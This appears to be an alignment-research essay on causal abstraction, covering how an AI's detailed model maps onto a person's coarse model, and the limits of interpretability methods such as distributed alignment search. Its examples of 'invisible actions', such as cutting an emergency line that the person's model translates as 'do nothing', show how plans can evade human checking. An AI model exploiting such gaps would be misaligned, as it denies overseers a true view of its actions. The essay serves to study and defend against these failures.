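Suppose a patient has an emergency button at home. In the AI's model, X records whether the patient presses the button, Z whether a signal reaches the dispatcher, and Y whether an ambulance comes. A background variable determines X, and the other equations are Z = X and Y = Z. The patient has never thought about the signal, so their model contains only X' and Y', with Y' = X'. The state map tau(x, z, y) = (x, y) drops Z.

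Setting Z to 0 leaves all four coarse states possible, so it translates as "do nothing". The table shows what happens in a context where the patient presses the button.

| Fine intervention | Result (X, Z, Y) | Translated result | Translated intervention | Patient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | Do nothing | (1, 1) |
| Set Z to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | Do nothing | (1, 1) |
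| Set X to 1 and Z to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | Set X' to 1 | (1, 1) |

Cutting the line changes Y from 1 to 0, but the patient's model still predicts an ambulance. An invisible action can also be combined with a visible one, as in the last row. If the AI proposes to press the button and cut the line, the patient sees only "press the button".

The fine model has 27 interventions, counting "do nothing", because each of its three variables can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. All 27 have a translation, but four give the wrong result, which is enough to rule out strong abstraction.

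Strong abstraction fails here, as it did with the chemical in the water, because the person's model omits a link in a causal chain. It would fail even if the AI couldn't affect the link, since the definition covers every intervention the fine model can express. Xia and Bareinboim point out that some interventions in a model may not correspond to any explicit action. If nothing the AI does can affect the line, the failure is harmless, and designers can use a tau-abstraction that leaves Z off the list.

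### Two readings of the same definition

This result conflicts with a claim in the paper that introduced strong abstraction. Beckers and Halpern write that all three examples in Rubenstein and colleagues are constructive abstractions, which would make them strong abstractions too. One of the three is removing variables from a model. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this gives an exact transformation either when the removed variables affect nothing else or when no allowed intervention sets them.

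The claim holds for variables that affect nothing else. If a light on the dispatcher's desk shows that a call has arrived, and nothing depends on it, then switching it off translates as "do nothing" in the patient's model. But the emergency line affects the ambulance, so removing it is safe only while interventions on it are not on the list of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples would stop being exact with larger sets of interventions. Strong abstraction automatically adds interventions on the line to that list, which makes the claim false.

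Their example of a process that settles into an equilibrium has a milder kind of invisible action. The coarse model records only where the process settles. A single disturbance translates as "do nothing", and under their assumptions the process still settles in the same place. If the AI opens a window for a minute, someone who cares only about the room's final temperature can ignore it, but someone in the room at the time may care about the temporary change.

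Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting which fine interventions they map. They assign each coarse variable its own cluster of fine variables and put the rest in a "forgotten" set. Their intervention map covers only interventions that set whole clusters and no forgotten variables. The table compares this rule with the map derived from the state map.

| Fine intervention | Derived from the state map | Whole clusters only |
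|---|---|---|
| Cut the emergency line | Do nothing | None |
| Press the button and cut the line | Set X' to 1 | None |
| Remove the first of two bulbs | Do nothing | None |
| Make voter 3 vote in favour | None | None |
| Fix all 33 votes in the first group | Set the group's total | Set the group's total |

Under the whole-cluster rule, the patient's model counts as a constructive abstraction of the AI's. Geiger and colleagues treat removing variables as one of three basic operations from which every such abstraction can be built. In one of their examples, a small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2, using three intermediate quantities: x1 − x2, or zero if that is negative; x2 − x1, or zero if that is negative; and x1 + x2. The network outputs half their sum. For the inputs 3 and 5, the quantities are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

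The simplified model drops the third quantity and computes x1 + x2 directly from the inputs, which still gives 5. Setting the dropped quantity to zero lowers the network's output to 1, but the definition places no condition on that intervention. Lorenz and Tull observe that a notion of abstraction is only as strong as the interventions it covers. Leaving this one out is reasonable for researchers who want to know whether a network carries out a certain algorithm, but it gives less assurance about an AI that can act on the dropped variables.

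The whole-cluster rule does have one clear advantage for human values. It turns invisible actions into untranslated ones, so designers at least know that the person's model makes no prediction about them.

Designers who choose the intervention map themselves can sometimes do better still. Cutting the emergency line has exactly the effect of "set Y' to 0" in the patient's model, because no ambulance comes whether or not the patient presses the button. If the designers translate the action this way, the patient can see what is wrong with the plan.

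A problem arises if the AI cuts the line and then sends an ambulance anyway. In the fine model, the second step adds to the first, but in the patient's model it is "set Y' to 1", which contradicts the first step, "set Y' to 0". Rubenstein and colleagues require the intervention map to preserve order, which excludes this pair of interventions. Lorenz and Tull drop this requirement.

Not every broken link will match an intervention that fixes a value. If a patient can call an ambulance by pressing a button, but a neighbour may also phone for help, cutting the button's line makes an ambulance less likely without ruling it out. A soft intervention of the kind Massidda and colleagues study could express this by changing the rule "an ambulance comes if the patient presses the button or the neighbour phones" to "an ambulance comes if the neighbour phones".

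### Forbidding untranslated actions

Some AI actions will still have no good translation into the human's model. None of the definitions specifies what an AI should do about them, but we can infer the drawbacks of various responses.

The most cautious response is to forbid actions that have no counterpart. If designers use the derived intervention map, this ban stops the AI from switching off one room's lamp but allows it to cut the emergency line, because the map translates cutting the line as "do nothing". The ban therefore needs the whole-cluster rule or the test for harmless actions.

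Even with the whole-cluster rule, banning actions that have no translation gives odd results, because having a translation is no evidence that an action is acceptable. In the election, the ban stops the AI from fixing one person's vote but allows it to fix the votes of an entire group of 33, since the human's model contains the group's total. Of the about 6 × 10^29 sets of voters that the AI could target, only seven consist of whole groups.

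A strict ban would also make the AI nearly useless, because almost any physical action affects something that people leave out of their models, even if it is only the temperature of a processor. Many of the most valuable things an advanced AI could do, such as developing a new kind of medicine, would involve variables its users have never heard of. A workable ban would have to exempt actions whose side effects pass the test for harmless actions, and that exemption requires trusting the AI's model and the state map.

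### Scoring actions by their translated outcomes

The AI can also ignore the intervention map and judge the action by its pulled-back utility, which doesn't require the action to have a translation.

Suppose the patient presses the button on 10% of nights, and values a night at 0 if they press it and no ambulance comes, and at 1 otherwise. The expected pulled-back utility is 1 if the line is left alone and 0.9 if it is cut. Suppose cutting the line also saves money, which the patient values at 0.05 a night. An AI that scores translated outcomes compares 0.95 with 1 and keeps the line. Someone who checks the plan in the patient's model compares 1.05 with 1 and approves cutting it.

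The score is trustworthy only if the fine model predicts the action's effects correctly and the state map translates the resulting states correctly. People can check how the map translates a dead emergency line because that fault is familiar. They have no experience of a brain that the AI has rewired, and the map may translate it as "happy" for a bad reason, as the smile map does.

The utility function also has to be meaningful for the translated state. In the patient's model, "button pressed, no ambulance" never happens unless somebody intervenes. The patient may therefore never have considered how bad it would be, though in this case it is easy to ask them.

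A harder problem is that people may care about the omitted variable itself. Suppose someone's model of breakfast contains the price of eggs and whether there are any in the fridge, but not the hens. A state map that drops the hens gives the same score however the AI treats them. If the person would care about the hens after learning about them, the score will be wrong even if every prediction and every translated state is right.

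Geiger and colleagues allow partial state maps, which offer some protection against unfamiliar states. In one of their networks, pairs of numbers represent three shapes, and the map is undefined for every other pair. Designers could similarly define the state map only where people have checked it.

An action that may lead outside this region then gets a range of scores. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the states where the map is defined contribute m to the expected score, and the action leads elsewhere with probability p. If the map is right wherever it is defined, then

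m ≤ true expected utility ≤ m + p

With m = 0.80 and p = 0.05, the true value is between 0.80 and 0.85. The AI could safely prefer this action to an alternative worth 0.78, but it should not decide by itself if the alternative is worth 0.82. The guarantee depends on the map having no errors in the checked region. That assumption is riskier when the AI searches many actions for the highest score.

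### Asking the person

If an AI can't decide from the scores, it can ask the patient. It can tell them that, under the plan, no ambulance will come when they press the button, and it doesn't need to explain how the emergency line works. The patient can judge that outcome in their own terms, even though their model contains no action that would cause it.

This works less well for the hens. If the AI asks a question using only the person's concepts, it will mention the price of eggs and the contents of the fridge, and the person will answer without learning what matters. The AI therefore has to mention some of the variables that the state map drops, and somebody has to decide which. There may be billions, and most, like the grain of dust, are uninteresting.

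One way to limit the number of questions is to ask about an action only when the range of its possible scores overlaps with that of the best alternative, and to ask about each kind of omitted variable only the first time the AI proposes to change one substantially. The answers can then become part of the person's model. This still takes people's time, and it relies on the AI to describe its plans honestly.

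### Enlarging the person's model

If the patient learns about the signal, the patient's model can include it, with the equations Z' = X' and Y' = Z'. "Set Z to 0" now translates as "set Z' to 0", and the patient's model correctly predicts that no ambulance will come.

Under the derived map, however, adding one variable is rarely enough. The signal may pass through a telephone exchange before it reaches the dispatcher. Disabling the exchange also translates as "do nothing", because the new variable represents only whether the dispatcher receives the signal. To satisfy strong abstraction, the patient would need to learn every link in the chain. With an intervention map that designers choose, a single variable for "the call gets through" can represent all the links, since a break in any of them has the same effect. People then need to learn about a link only if it has separate effects on things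 they value or, like the hens, matters in itself.

Even so, nobody could learn everything relevant to an advanced AI's plans, but different people could supply different parts of the model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) develops a way to connect several detailed models to one coarse model. A causal embedding lets a detailed model account for only part of the coarse one, whereas an ordinary abstraction requires it to account for the whole.

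Their example is a forest. The coarse model contains human hunting, predators, deer and squirrels. One group of researchers has a model of hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another has a model of wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. An embedding of the second model has three parts:

1. A choice of relevant variables in each model. Here these are all five detailed variables, and the coarse variables for predators, deer and squirrels.
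2. An assignment of detailed variables to coarse ones. Wolves and eagles go to predators, and both kinds of deer go to deer.
3. A map that computes each coarse value from the detailed ones, in this case by adding up the animals.

An embedding must also preserve the pattern of causation. One relevant coarse variable may affect another, directly or through variables outside the selection, exactly when the same is true of some of their detailed counterparts. A similar condition applies to common causes. The two routes can still give different numbers. Schooltink and Zennaro measure the error as the largest gap between them, over all choices of which relevant coarse variables to set and which to observe, and call the embedding consistent if the error is zero.

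For human values, this suggests a division of labour, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The person keeps a coarse model, and specialists provide detailed models of its parts. When the AI proposes an action that affects the berry bushes, an ecologist can assess it in a model that includes the bushes, and the embedding translates the result into numbers of deer and squirrels. The person then judges an outcome they understand, and the ecologist, who understands the means, checks the AI's prediction.

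Combining models can also improve predictions. Schooltink and Zennaro simulated the forest and drew 2,000 samples for the first detailed model and 4,000 for the second. They estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together, using each dataset alone and then both. The error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 0.34 with the first dataset, 0.77 with the second and 0.22 with both.

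Several consistent embeddings don't always determine a single combined model. Suppose one model relates exercise to sleep and another relates sleep to mood. Schooltink and Zennaro give an example of this form in which both embeddings match all the observed probabilities but leave open the probability of the third variable given the first two. Combined models that fit both embeddings could therefore predict different moods for someone who exercises and sleeps badly. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the combined model is unique if at least one detailed model covers each causal arrow and each common cause. An AI that must act before anyone knows which combined model is right could compute a plan's value under every one that fits.

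Embeddings can also leave actions invisible, because the consistency check sets only the relevant variables. In Schooltink and Zennaro's simulation, which uses equations they chose without basing them on real data, a forest with 100 wolves, 10 eagles, a hunting level of 15 and a berry level of 1 has 135 fallow deer and 55 red deer. Halving the berry level reduces both deer populations to zero, and the squirrels die out too. The embedding of the first detailed model drops the berries, so a person who looks only at the combined model sees no action. The ecologist's model therefore has to remain available after the merger, and the AI has to consult it whenever it acts on something the merger left out.

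## Constructive abstraction: a separate cluster of variables for each human concept

The forest embedding gives each coarse concept its own detailed variables: wolves and eagles make up the predators, and red and fallow deer make up the deer. Constructive abstraction makes this a requirement for the whole state map. Beckers and Halpern define it as a strong abstraction in which the fine variables divide into

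- one non-empty cluster for each coarse variable, with no variable in two clusters
- a remainder, possibly empty, that the state map ignores.

Each coarse variable has its own map, which reads only its own cluster. If z1, ..., zn are the values of the clusters in a fine state v, then

tau(v) = (tau_1(z1), ..., tau_n(zn))

In the election, the first group's 33 votes form one cluster, and that cluster's map adds them up.

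Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice. Combining small variables into large ones is perhaps the most common approach to abstraction. They found this definition the cleanest and arguably the easiest to use, though they thought weaker definitions would suit some applications better. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls constructive abstraction the most common type and the only one that can meet the conditions the paper treats as realistic.

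Separate clusters guarantee that every coarse intervention can be implemented. To set one coarse variable, the AI sets that variable's cluster and leaves the other clusters alone, so the other coarse variables can still take any value.

Separate clusters also rule out some bad state maps without a list of interventions. The inverted map of the lit room swaps "lit" and "dark" when both lamps are off, so its translation of the light depends on the bulbs, which already belong to the cluster for "lamp on". The map that infers both happiness and greetings from greetings fails for the same reason. However, a map that swaps labels within each cluster can still pass, such as the one that translates "untreated" as "treated" and "still ill" as "recovered".

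Separate clusters also help when the two models agree only approximately. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the state map has separate clusters and the models meet a consistency condition, one can find a similar fine model for which the agreement is exact. Comparing that model with the AI's own would show where the person's understanding is wrong. Finding this model takes time polynomial in the number of allowed interventions times the number of fine contexts, but that product is enormous for a detailed model of the world.

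### Ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues build every such clustering from three operations. The first drops the remainder. The second merges each cluster into a single variable, whose value is the list of the old variables' values. The third merges some of those lists into a single value. In the election, the second operation turns 33 votes into one variable with 2^33 possible values, and the third merges all lists with the same total, which leaves 34 possible values.

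The third operation can destroy the abstraction, as a network for finding the larger of two numbers shows. Once x1 + x2 is dropped as a separate quantity, the output is half the sum of x1, x2 and a remaining pair of variables. The pair is x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, each replaced by zero if it is negative. Geiger and colleagues then reduce the pair to a yes-or-no variable for whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The final model outputs x1 if the answer is yes and x2 if it is no.

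This works if nobody intervenes. For the inputs 3 and 5, the pair is (0, 2), the answer is no, and both models output 5. Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction, but it fails their definition once someone sets the pair. Setting it to (2, 0) for the same inputs makes the network output 5, and setting it to (4, 0) makes the network output 6. Both settings translate as "yes", but the final model outputs 3 for "yes". As with total cholesterol, merging values is safe only if they have the same effects on everything else in the coarse model.

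Merging variables can create causal loops. Suppose stress causes insomnia and insomnia causes fatigue. If someone thinks of stress and fatigue together as "feeling run-down", then in their model feeling run-down and insomnia cause each other. Geiger and colleagues allow such loops. Beckers and Halpern leave them out, but only to simplify their presentation.

### Total welfare and inequality

Some human concepts cannot have separate clusters. As an example that is not from the papers, suppose the AI's model contains the welfare of two people, w1 and w2, which can be any real numbers and have separate causes. The human's model contains the two people's total welfare, T = w1 + w2, and the inequality between them, I = |w1 − w2|. Unlike the two pixel counts, T and I can take any combination of values, as long as I is not negative.

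Constructive abstraction fails because its partition would have to assign each person's welfare to only one concept, and both concepts depend on both people. Strong abstraction also fails, because no fine intervention sets one concept and leaves the other free. Setting both welfare levels fixes both concepts. Setting only w1, say to 6, fixes neither concept but forces I = |T − 12|, which no intervention on the person's model can express. The person's model is still a tau-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting both levels.

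Designers can restore constructive abstraction by merging the two concepts into one variable whose value is the pair (T, I). The pair still contains both values, but total and inequality are no longer separate causes, so the person cannot ask what would happen if a policy fixed inequality and left the total to its usual causes.

Merging the values as well, into a single score such as T − I/2, hides more:

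| Outcome | w1 | w2 | Total | Inequality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the person's model also contains social unrest, which depends on inequality, the score is not an abstraction, because A and B have the same score but different amounts of unrest. If nothing in the model depends on inequality, the score is an abstraction under the whole-cluster rule, but not under the derived intervention map, which translates "set w1" as "do nothing". Under the whole-cluster rule, then, the person cannot see that one of the people in A is twice as well off as the other. If they change their mind about the trade-off and decide that inequality matters twice as much, A is worth 8 and B is still worth 10, but nobody can work this out from the original scores.

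This failure is a poor reason to reject the person's concepts. The pulled-back utility, w1 + w2 − |w1 − w2|/2, ranks every outcome correctly without any clusters. Other moral concepts overlap in the same way, because they concern the same people.

A better solution is to put the two welfare levels in the person's model, each with its own cluster, and calculate total and inequality from them inside the utility function. Applying the definition then tests whether the two models match for each individual. This is practical for a family but not for a country, where someone checking a plan has to think in totals and tau-abstraction with joint interventions is more suitable. Re-describing the two levels as a sum and a difference would also separate the concepts, but the freedom to re-describe variables has its own risks.

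### Does strong abstraction imply separate clusters?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. If they are right, requiring strong abstraction would already exclude all overlapping concepts.

In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth objected that constructive abstraction cannot handle a change of ontology. A physicist can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of each particle, or by the density of mass and momentum at each place. The two descriptions contain the same information. A coarse fluid model is a constructive abstraction of the densities but not of the particles, because the set of particles at each place depends on their positions. Wentworth later withdrew the example because the fluid model is not even a tau-abstraction of the particles.

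His replacement scrambles some of the fine variables at random, and the state map unscrambles them. A hospital version is easier to test. The AI's model has five yes-or-no variables: whether Ann has an infection, whether Bob has one, whether they have swapped beds, whether the patient in bed 1 has a fever, and whether the patient in bed 2 has one. Patients have a fever exactly when they have an infection. The person's model has four variables, which record whether each patient has an infection and whether each has a fever. The state map uses the bed-swap variable to match each bed to its patient.

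Wentworth's version adds an independent random influence to each scrambled variable, here each bed. The example is then no longer a strong abstraction. If bed 1 is draughty and gives its occupant a fever, swapping the patients changes who has the fever, but the derived intervention map sends the swap to "do nothing". The probabilities still match, because the random influences on the two beds have the same distribution, but strong abstraction requires agreement in every context.

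The example works if the random influences are left out or belong to the patients instead of the beds. The table shows some translations in the version without random influences.

| Fine intervention | Translation |
|---|---|
| Swap the patients | Do nothing |
| End any fever in bed 1 | None |
| Put Ann in bed 1 and end any fever there | End Ann's fever |
| End any fever in both beds | End both patients' fevers |

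Of the 243 fine interventions, 189 have a translation, and the two routes agree for all 189 in every context. The translations include all 81 interventions on the person's model. The abstraction is therefore strong, but the state map is not constructive, because both patients' fevers depend on the same three fine variables.

Wentworth doubted that any other state map would make the person's model a constructive abstraction, but did not rule it out. In the hospital version, we can check every way to form the clusters. Each of the four coarse variables needs its own cluster, so we must either ignore one of the five fine variables or merge two of them, which gives 15 ways. In 14 of these, some cluster has more causes or more effects than any variable in the person's model. The other way merges the two beds. The remaining three clusters then have no causal links to one another, but any three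 of the person's variables include an infection and the fever it causes.

The conjecture is therefore false unless someone adds a condition that excludes this case. The obvious conditions would not exclude it, because the hospital model is finite, has no causal loops, and needs no background variable that affects two variables directly. This argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

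The published results are narrower. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves the conjecture for linear models with a linear state map, assuming that effects never cancel out. Taken literally, the paper's definition covers very little, because sums fail strong abstraction for the same reason averages do. A linear map passes only if each coarse variable is a multiple of a single fine one.

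Englberger and Dhami offer counterexamples in which concepts correspond to tilted directions in a space of fine variables, much as total welfare is a diagonal direction in the plane of w1 and w2. These counterexamples rely on interventions that change the value along one such direction without changing the values along the others. Beckers and Halpern's interventions can only set fine variables to fixed values, so the counterexamples do not refute the original conjecture.

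### Clusters that depend on the state

Wentworth also suggested letting the clusters depend on the fine state, and knew of no counterexample to the conjecture with that change. The hospital example fits this looser definition because the cluster for Ann's fever contains bed 1 before the swap and bed 2 after it.

Carrying human values into an AI's model may require letting the clusters change. People care about particular individuals, but the model may have variables for beds, camera images or account numbers instead. If the clusters are fixed, concern for Ann, who is in bed 1, could become concern for whoever is in that bed.

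The interventions would need the same flexibility. Under strong abstraction, the only way to end Ann's fever and leave Bob's alone is to fix who is in which bed and then end the fever in Ann's bed. A nurse would find Ann and treat her, but this follows a rule that depends on the state, so it isn't a fixed setting of variables.

Flexible clusters can also allow bad maps. If the state could change how the map reads a variable, the inverted map of the lit room would be allowed again, because it reads the light normally when a lamp is on and backwards when both are off. The state should therefore determine only which variables the map reads. Even then, a map could read happiness from the right variable in familiar situations and from smiles once someone wears the smile device. Designers would have to check the rule that selects the variables as carefully as the state map. For Ann, the rule is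 easy to check because people can see which bed she is in.

### Matching each equation separately

Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter definition, mechanism-level abstraction. A constructive abstraction compares the results of whole models under interventions. A mechanism-level abstraction also requires each equation in the coarse model to match its own piece of the fine model. The piece takes the clusters of a coarse variable's direct causes as inputs, and its output is that variable's cluster. For every input x,

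tau(Piece(x)) = Equation(tau(x))

Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction meets this requirement exactly when its clusters satisfy a condition on the fine model's causal arrows. Each coarse variable has a list containing the fine variables in its cluster and any others that can influence the cluster along a path that avoids the clusters of the coarse variable's direct causes. If the equations contain no randomness, no list may include a variable from another coarse variable's cluster. If they may contain randomness, no two lists may share a variable. The election example satisfies both versions of the condition.

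A transfer between two people shows what the stricter definition can detect. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 10, and a policy P takes 3 units from the second person and gives them to the first, so that w1 = 5 + 3P and w2 = 5 − 3P. The human's model contains only the policy and total welfare, which is 10 with or without the policy. This model is a constructive abstraction of the one with separate welfare levels. Setting P never changes the total, setting both welfare levels determines the total, and setting only one level corresponds to no intervention in the human's model.

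It is not a mechanism-level abstraction, because the policy influences the cluster for total welfare, but total welfare has no cause in the person's model. The failure reveals that the policy raises inequality from 0 to 6, an effect that the total does not show and that the person may well care about.

Lorenz and Tull also point out that their definition can be stated without mentioning interventions, by comparing the models' equations and their overall outputs. Designers would then not have to guess which actions a future AI might take. But each of the person's equations would have to be right, so false beliefs about causes would be a serious obstacle.

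Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every interesting constructive abstraction meets their condition when the equations contain no randomness. The transfer example suggests that some abstractions that matter for values don't meet it, because policies often help some people at others' expense. Adding inequality to the person's model would record the policy's effect, but total welfare and inequality would then need the same cluster of variables. Replacing total welfare with the two people's welfare levels records the effect and keeps the clusters separate.

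## Concepts spread across a network, and maps flexible enough to fit anything

Re-describing two people's welfare levels as a sum and a difference puts total welfare and inequality in separate clusters. So whether a coarse model counts as a constructive abstraction can depend on how someone describes the AI's model.

The fine models in earlier examples had named variables, such as H for happiness. A neural network represents the world with activations, the numbers its neurons pass from layer to layer. Activations have no names, so someone has to choose how to describe the network.

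*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three views of how networks encode concepts. The first is that each concept has its own neurons, as constructive abstraction requires. Researchers have found single neurons with clear meanings, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second, more popular view is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so a weighted sum of many neurons' activations reveals each one. The third and most permissive view allows any encoding, including curves. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

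### Clusters of new coordinates

Suppose two neurons encode whether a person is happy and whether they are smiling. Write H and S for these facts, each 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the activations be n1 = H + S and n2 = H − S. Neither neuron can serve as the cluster for happiness, because each also depends on smiling. Two new coordinates separate the concepts:

z1 = (n1 + n2)/2 = H
z2 = (n1 − n2)/2 = S

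For an unhappy person who is not smiling, the activations are (−2, 0), which become (−1, −1) in the new coordinates. To make the network represent this person as happy but still not smiling, a researcher sets the coordinates to (1, −1) and converts them back, which gives the activations (0, 2).

The function from activations to new coordinates is called an alignment map. It acts on each layer separately and must be invertible, so that every change to the coordinates can be translated into a change to the activations. A coarse model is a distributed abstraction of a network if it is a strong abstraction whose state map has separate clusters in the new coordinates. Constructive abstraction is the special case in which the alignment map leaves the activations unchanged.

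These interventions change only the AI's model of the world. Setting z1 to 1 shows what the AI would predict or do if it represented the person as happy. Designers can use this to find out which activations the state map should read.

### Searching for an alignment map

Strong abstraction covers every possible setting of the new coordinates. In practice, researchers test only settings that some input produces, and they often look for the map by distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and other researchers introduced. The researcher first writes down an algorithm, which is the coarse model, then chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get. As Sutter and colleagues describe it, the search then repeats these steps:

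1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source, apply the alignment map, and record the coordinates assigned to one of the algorithm's variables.
3. Run the network on the base up to the same layer, apply the map, and overwrite those coordinates with the recorded ones.
4. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
5. Run the algorithm on the base, with the variable set to the value it has for the source.
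6. If the two answers differ, adjust the alignment map to bring them closer. The network itself does not change.

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of new base-source pairs for which the two answers match.

One common test uses sentences like "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. For the source "Carl and Dora found a key. Carl gave it to", the value is "first". Writing this value into the network as it processes the sentence about Ann and Bob should make it answer "Bob".

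The score depends only on the final answers. The procedure never checks directly that the chosen coordinates hold what the researcher thinks they hold.

### A theorem that lets every algorithm pass

Sutter and colleagues prove that this test is empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that does the task, as long as the interventions use only settings that some input produces. The assumptions are:

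- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

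These assumptions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption about different inputs holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the usual design of a language model, when its weights are random and it computes with unlimited precision.

The proof constructs the alignment map. Because the inputs are countable, they produce only countably many states in a layer, while a coordinate can be any real number. The map can therefore give each of these states a different number in every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input.

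Overwriting one coordinate then creates a mixture in which the new coordinate identifies the source while the others still identify the base. If no ordinary input produces this mixture, the map's inverse can send it anywhere. In the proof, the inverse sends it to activations that lead the network to the answer the algorithm would give. There are always enough of these activations, because uncountably many lead to each answer.

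The algorithm's work thus happens inside the alignment map, and the network merely outputs the result.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a search finds such maps. Their flexible alignment maps were small neural networks that can run in reverse. In their first task, the input is two pairs of number lists, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one variable for each pair. Even when the network being studied was untrained, with random weights, the most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

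In the trained version of this network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which could be a clue to where the network compares the lists. Flexible maps were almost perfect in every layer, so their results gave no such clue.

The second task used the sentences about giving and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet the search aligned models of every size almost perfectly when their weights were random. It also aligned the two small trained models that could not do the task, though less accurately. The largest model began to do the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer alignment map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage.

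The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task. But the score counts only runs in which someone overwrites coordinates, so the alignment map can supply an ability the network lacks.

However, accuracy stayed near 50% for one matching-task algorithm, which stores a copy of the first list. The alignment map seems to have been too small to fit this algorithm. The map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%, even on the examples it had trained on.

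Sutter and colleagues offer two replies to their own result. One is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. Building the map in the proof requires perfect knowledge of the network, which is an extreme form of overfitting, and a map learned from limited data may fail on new cases. They tested this by training maps on sentences with one set of names and testing them on sentences with different names. Even the flexible map failed on the new names when the 410-million-parameter model had random weights. For the trained model, the flexible map worked perfectly and a linear map did fairly well.

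Their other reply is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A complex probe can memorize the answers, while a simple one can miss information the activations contain. Researchers proposed several ways to measure this trade-off but never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

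### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Someone adds a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is male and 1 when the subject is female, but gives it no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

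A made-up example shows how an alignment map can exploit the inert neuron. The neuron's activation is g, and the model's coordinate for the verb is v, which gives "is" when negative and "are" when positive. "The man" produces (g, v) = (−1, −0.5), and "the woman" produces (1, −0.5). The alignment map uses the diagonal coordinate z = (g + v)/√2. Replacing the man's z with the woman's adds 1 to both g and v, which gives (0, 0.5), so the model answers "are". The test suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women, although it never does so in ordinary use.

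Sutter and colleagues call such a coordinate a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with a direction that steers the output, even though the two are unrelated in the model's own computation. They leave "unrelated" partly informal because it is hard to define for a neural network.

They also prove that a linear map can create this link whenever the two classes of input are far enough apart. Overwriting the coordinate moves the model along the steering direction by k times the difference between source and base along the distinguishing direction, and the map can choose k. Let the classes be at least 2d apart, with a spread of at most s within each. The output is certain once the model is further than t from the centre of the steering direction. Ordinary states lie at most m from that centre and at least e from the thresholds at t and −t. The map then needs

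k × 2d > m + t, so that swapping between classes changes the output
k × s < e, so that swapping within a class does not

A suitable k exists if e/s > (m + t)/(2d). If the model's ordinary answers also match the algorithm's, the algorithm passes the whole test. A rotation does not let us choose k freely, so it needs a wider separation between the classes, but it can fail in the same way.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activations and then stretch two of the new coordinates. The first task was to make the subject's gender control the verb in real models, without an added neuron. In Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, the intervention multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a pure rotation. In OpenAI's older GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12.

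That parasite is harmless because nobody would believe that English verbs work this way. The second task tested a more plausible hypothesis, that a model doing addition has an internal variable for carrying a one. 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 does not. If the hypothesis is right, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 81. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

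Two checks suggest that the variable was a parasite. First, removing the two coordinates that the map had found barely affected the model's addition, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8% correct. Removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. This check is not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts. Second, the same kind of map could also make "carry" change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%, although a real carry changes it by 10.

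Another example in the paper is closer to human values. Llama had to judge whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The researchers found a map that made the topic, food or entertainment, control the verdict. On average, overwriting the topic made the intended verdict 37 times more probable relative to the other. All the test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from the training set. Testing on new words therefore did not expose this parasite, although it had exposed the flexible map on a random network.

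### A human concept that the AI does not use

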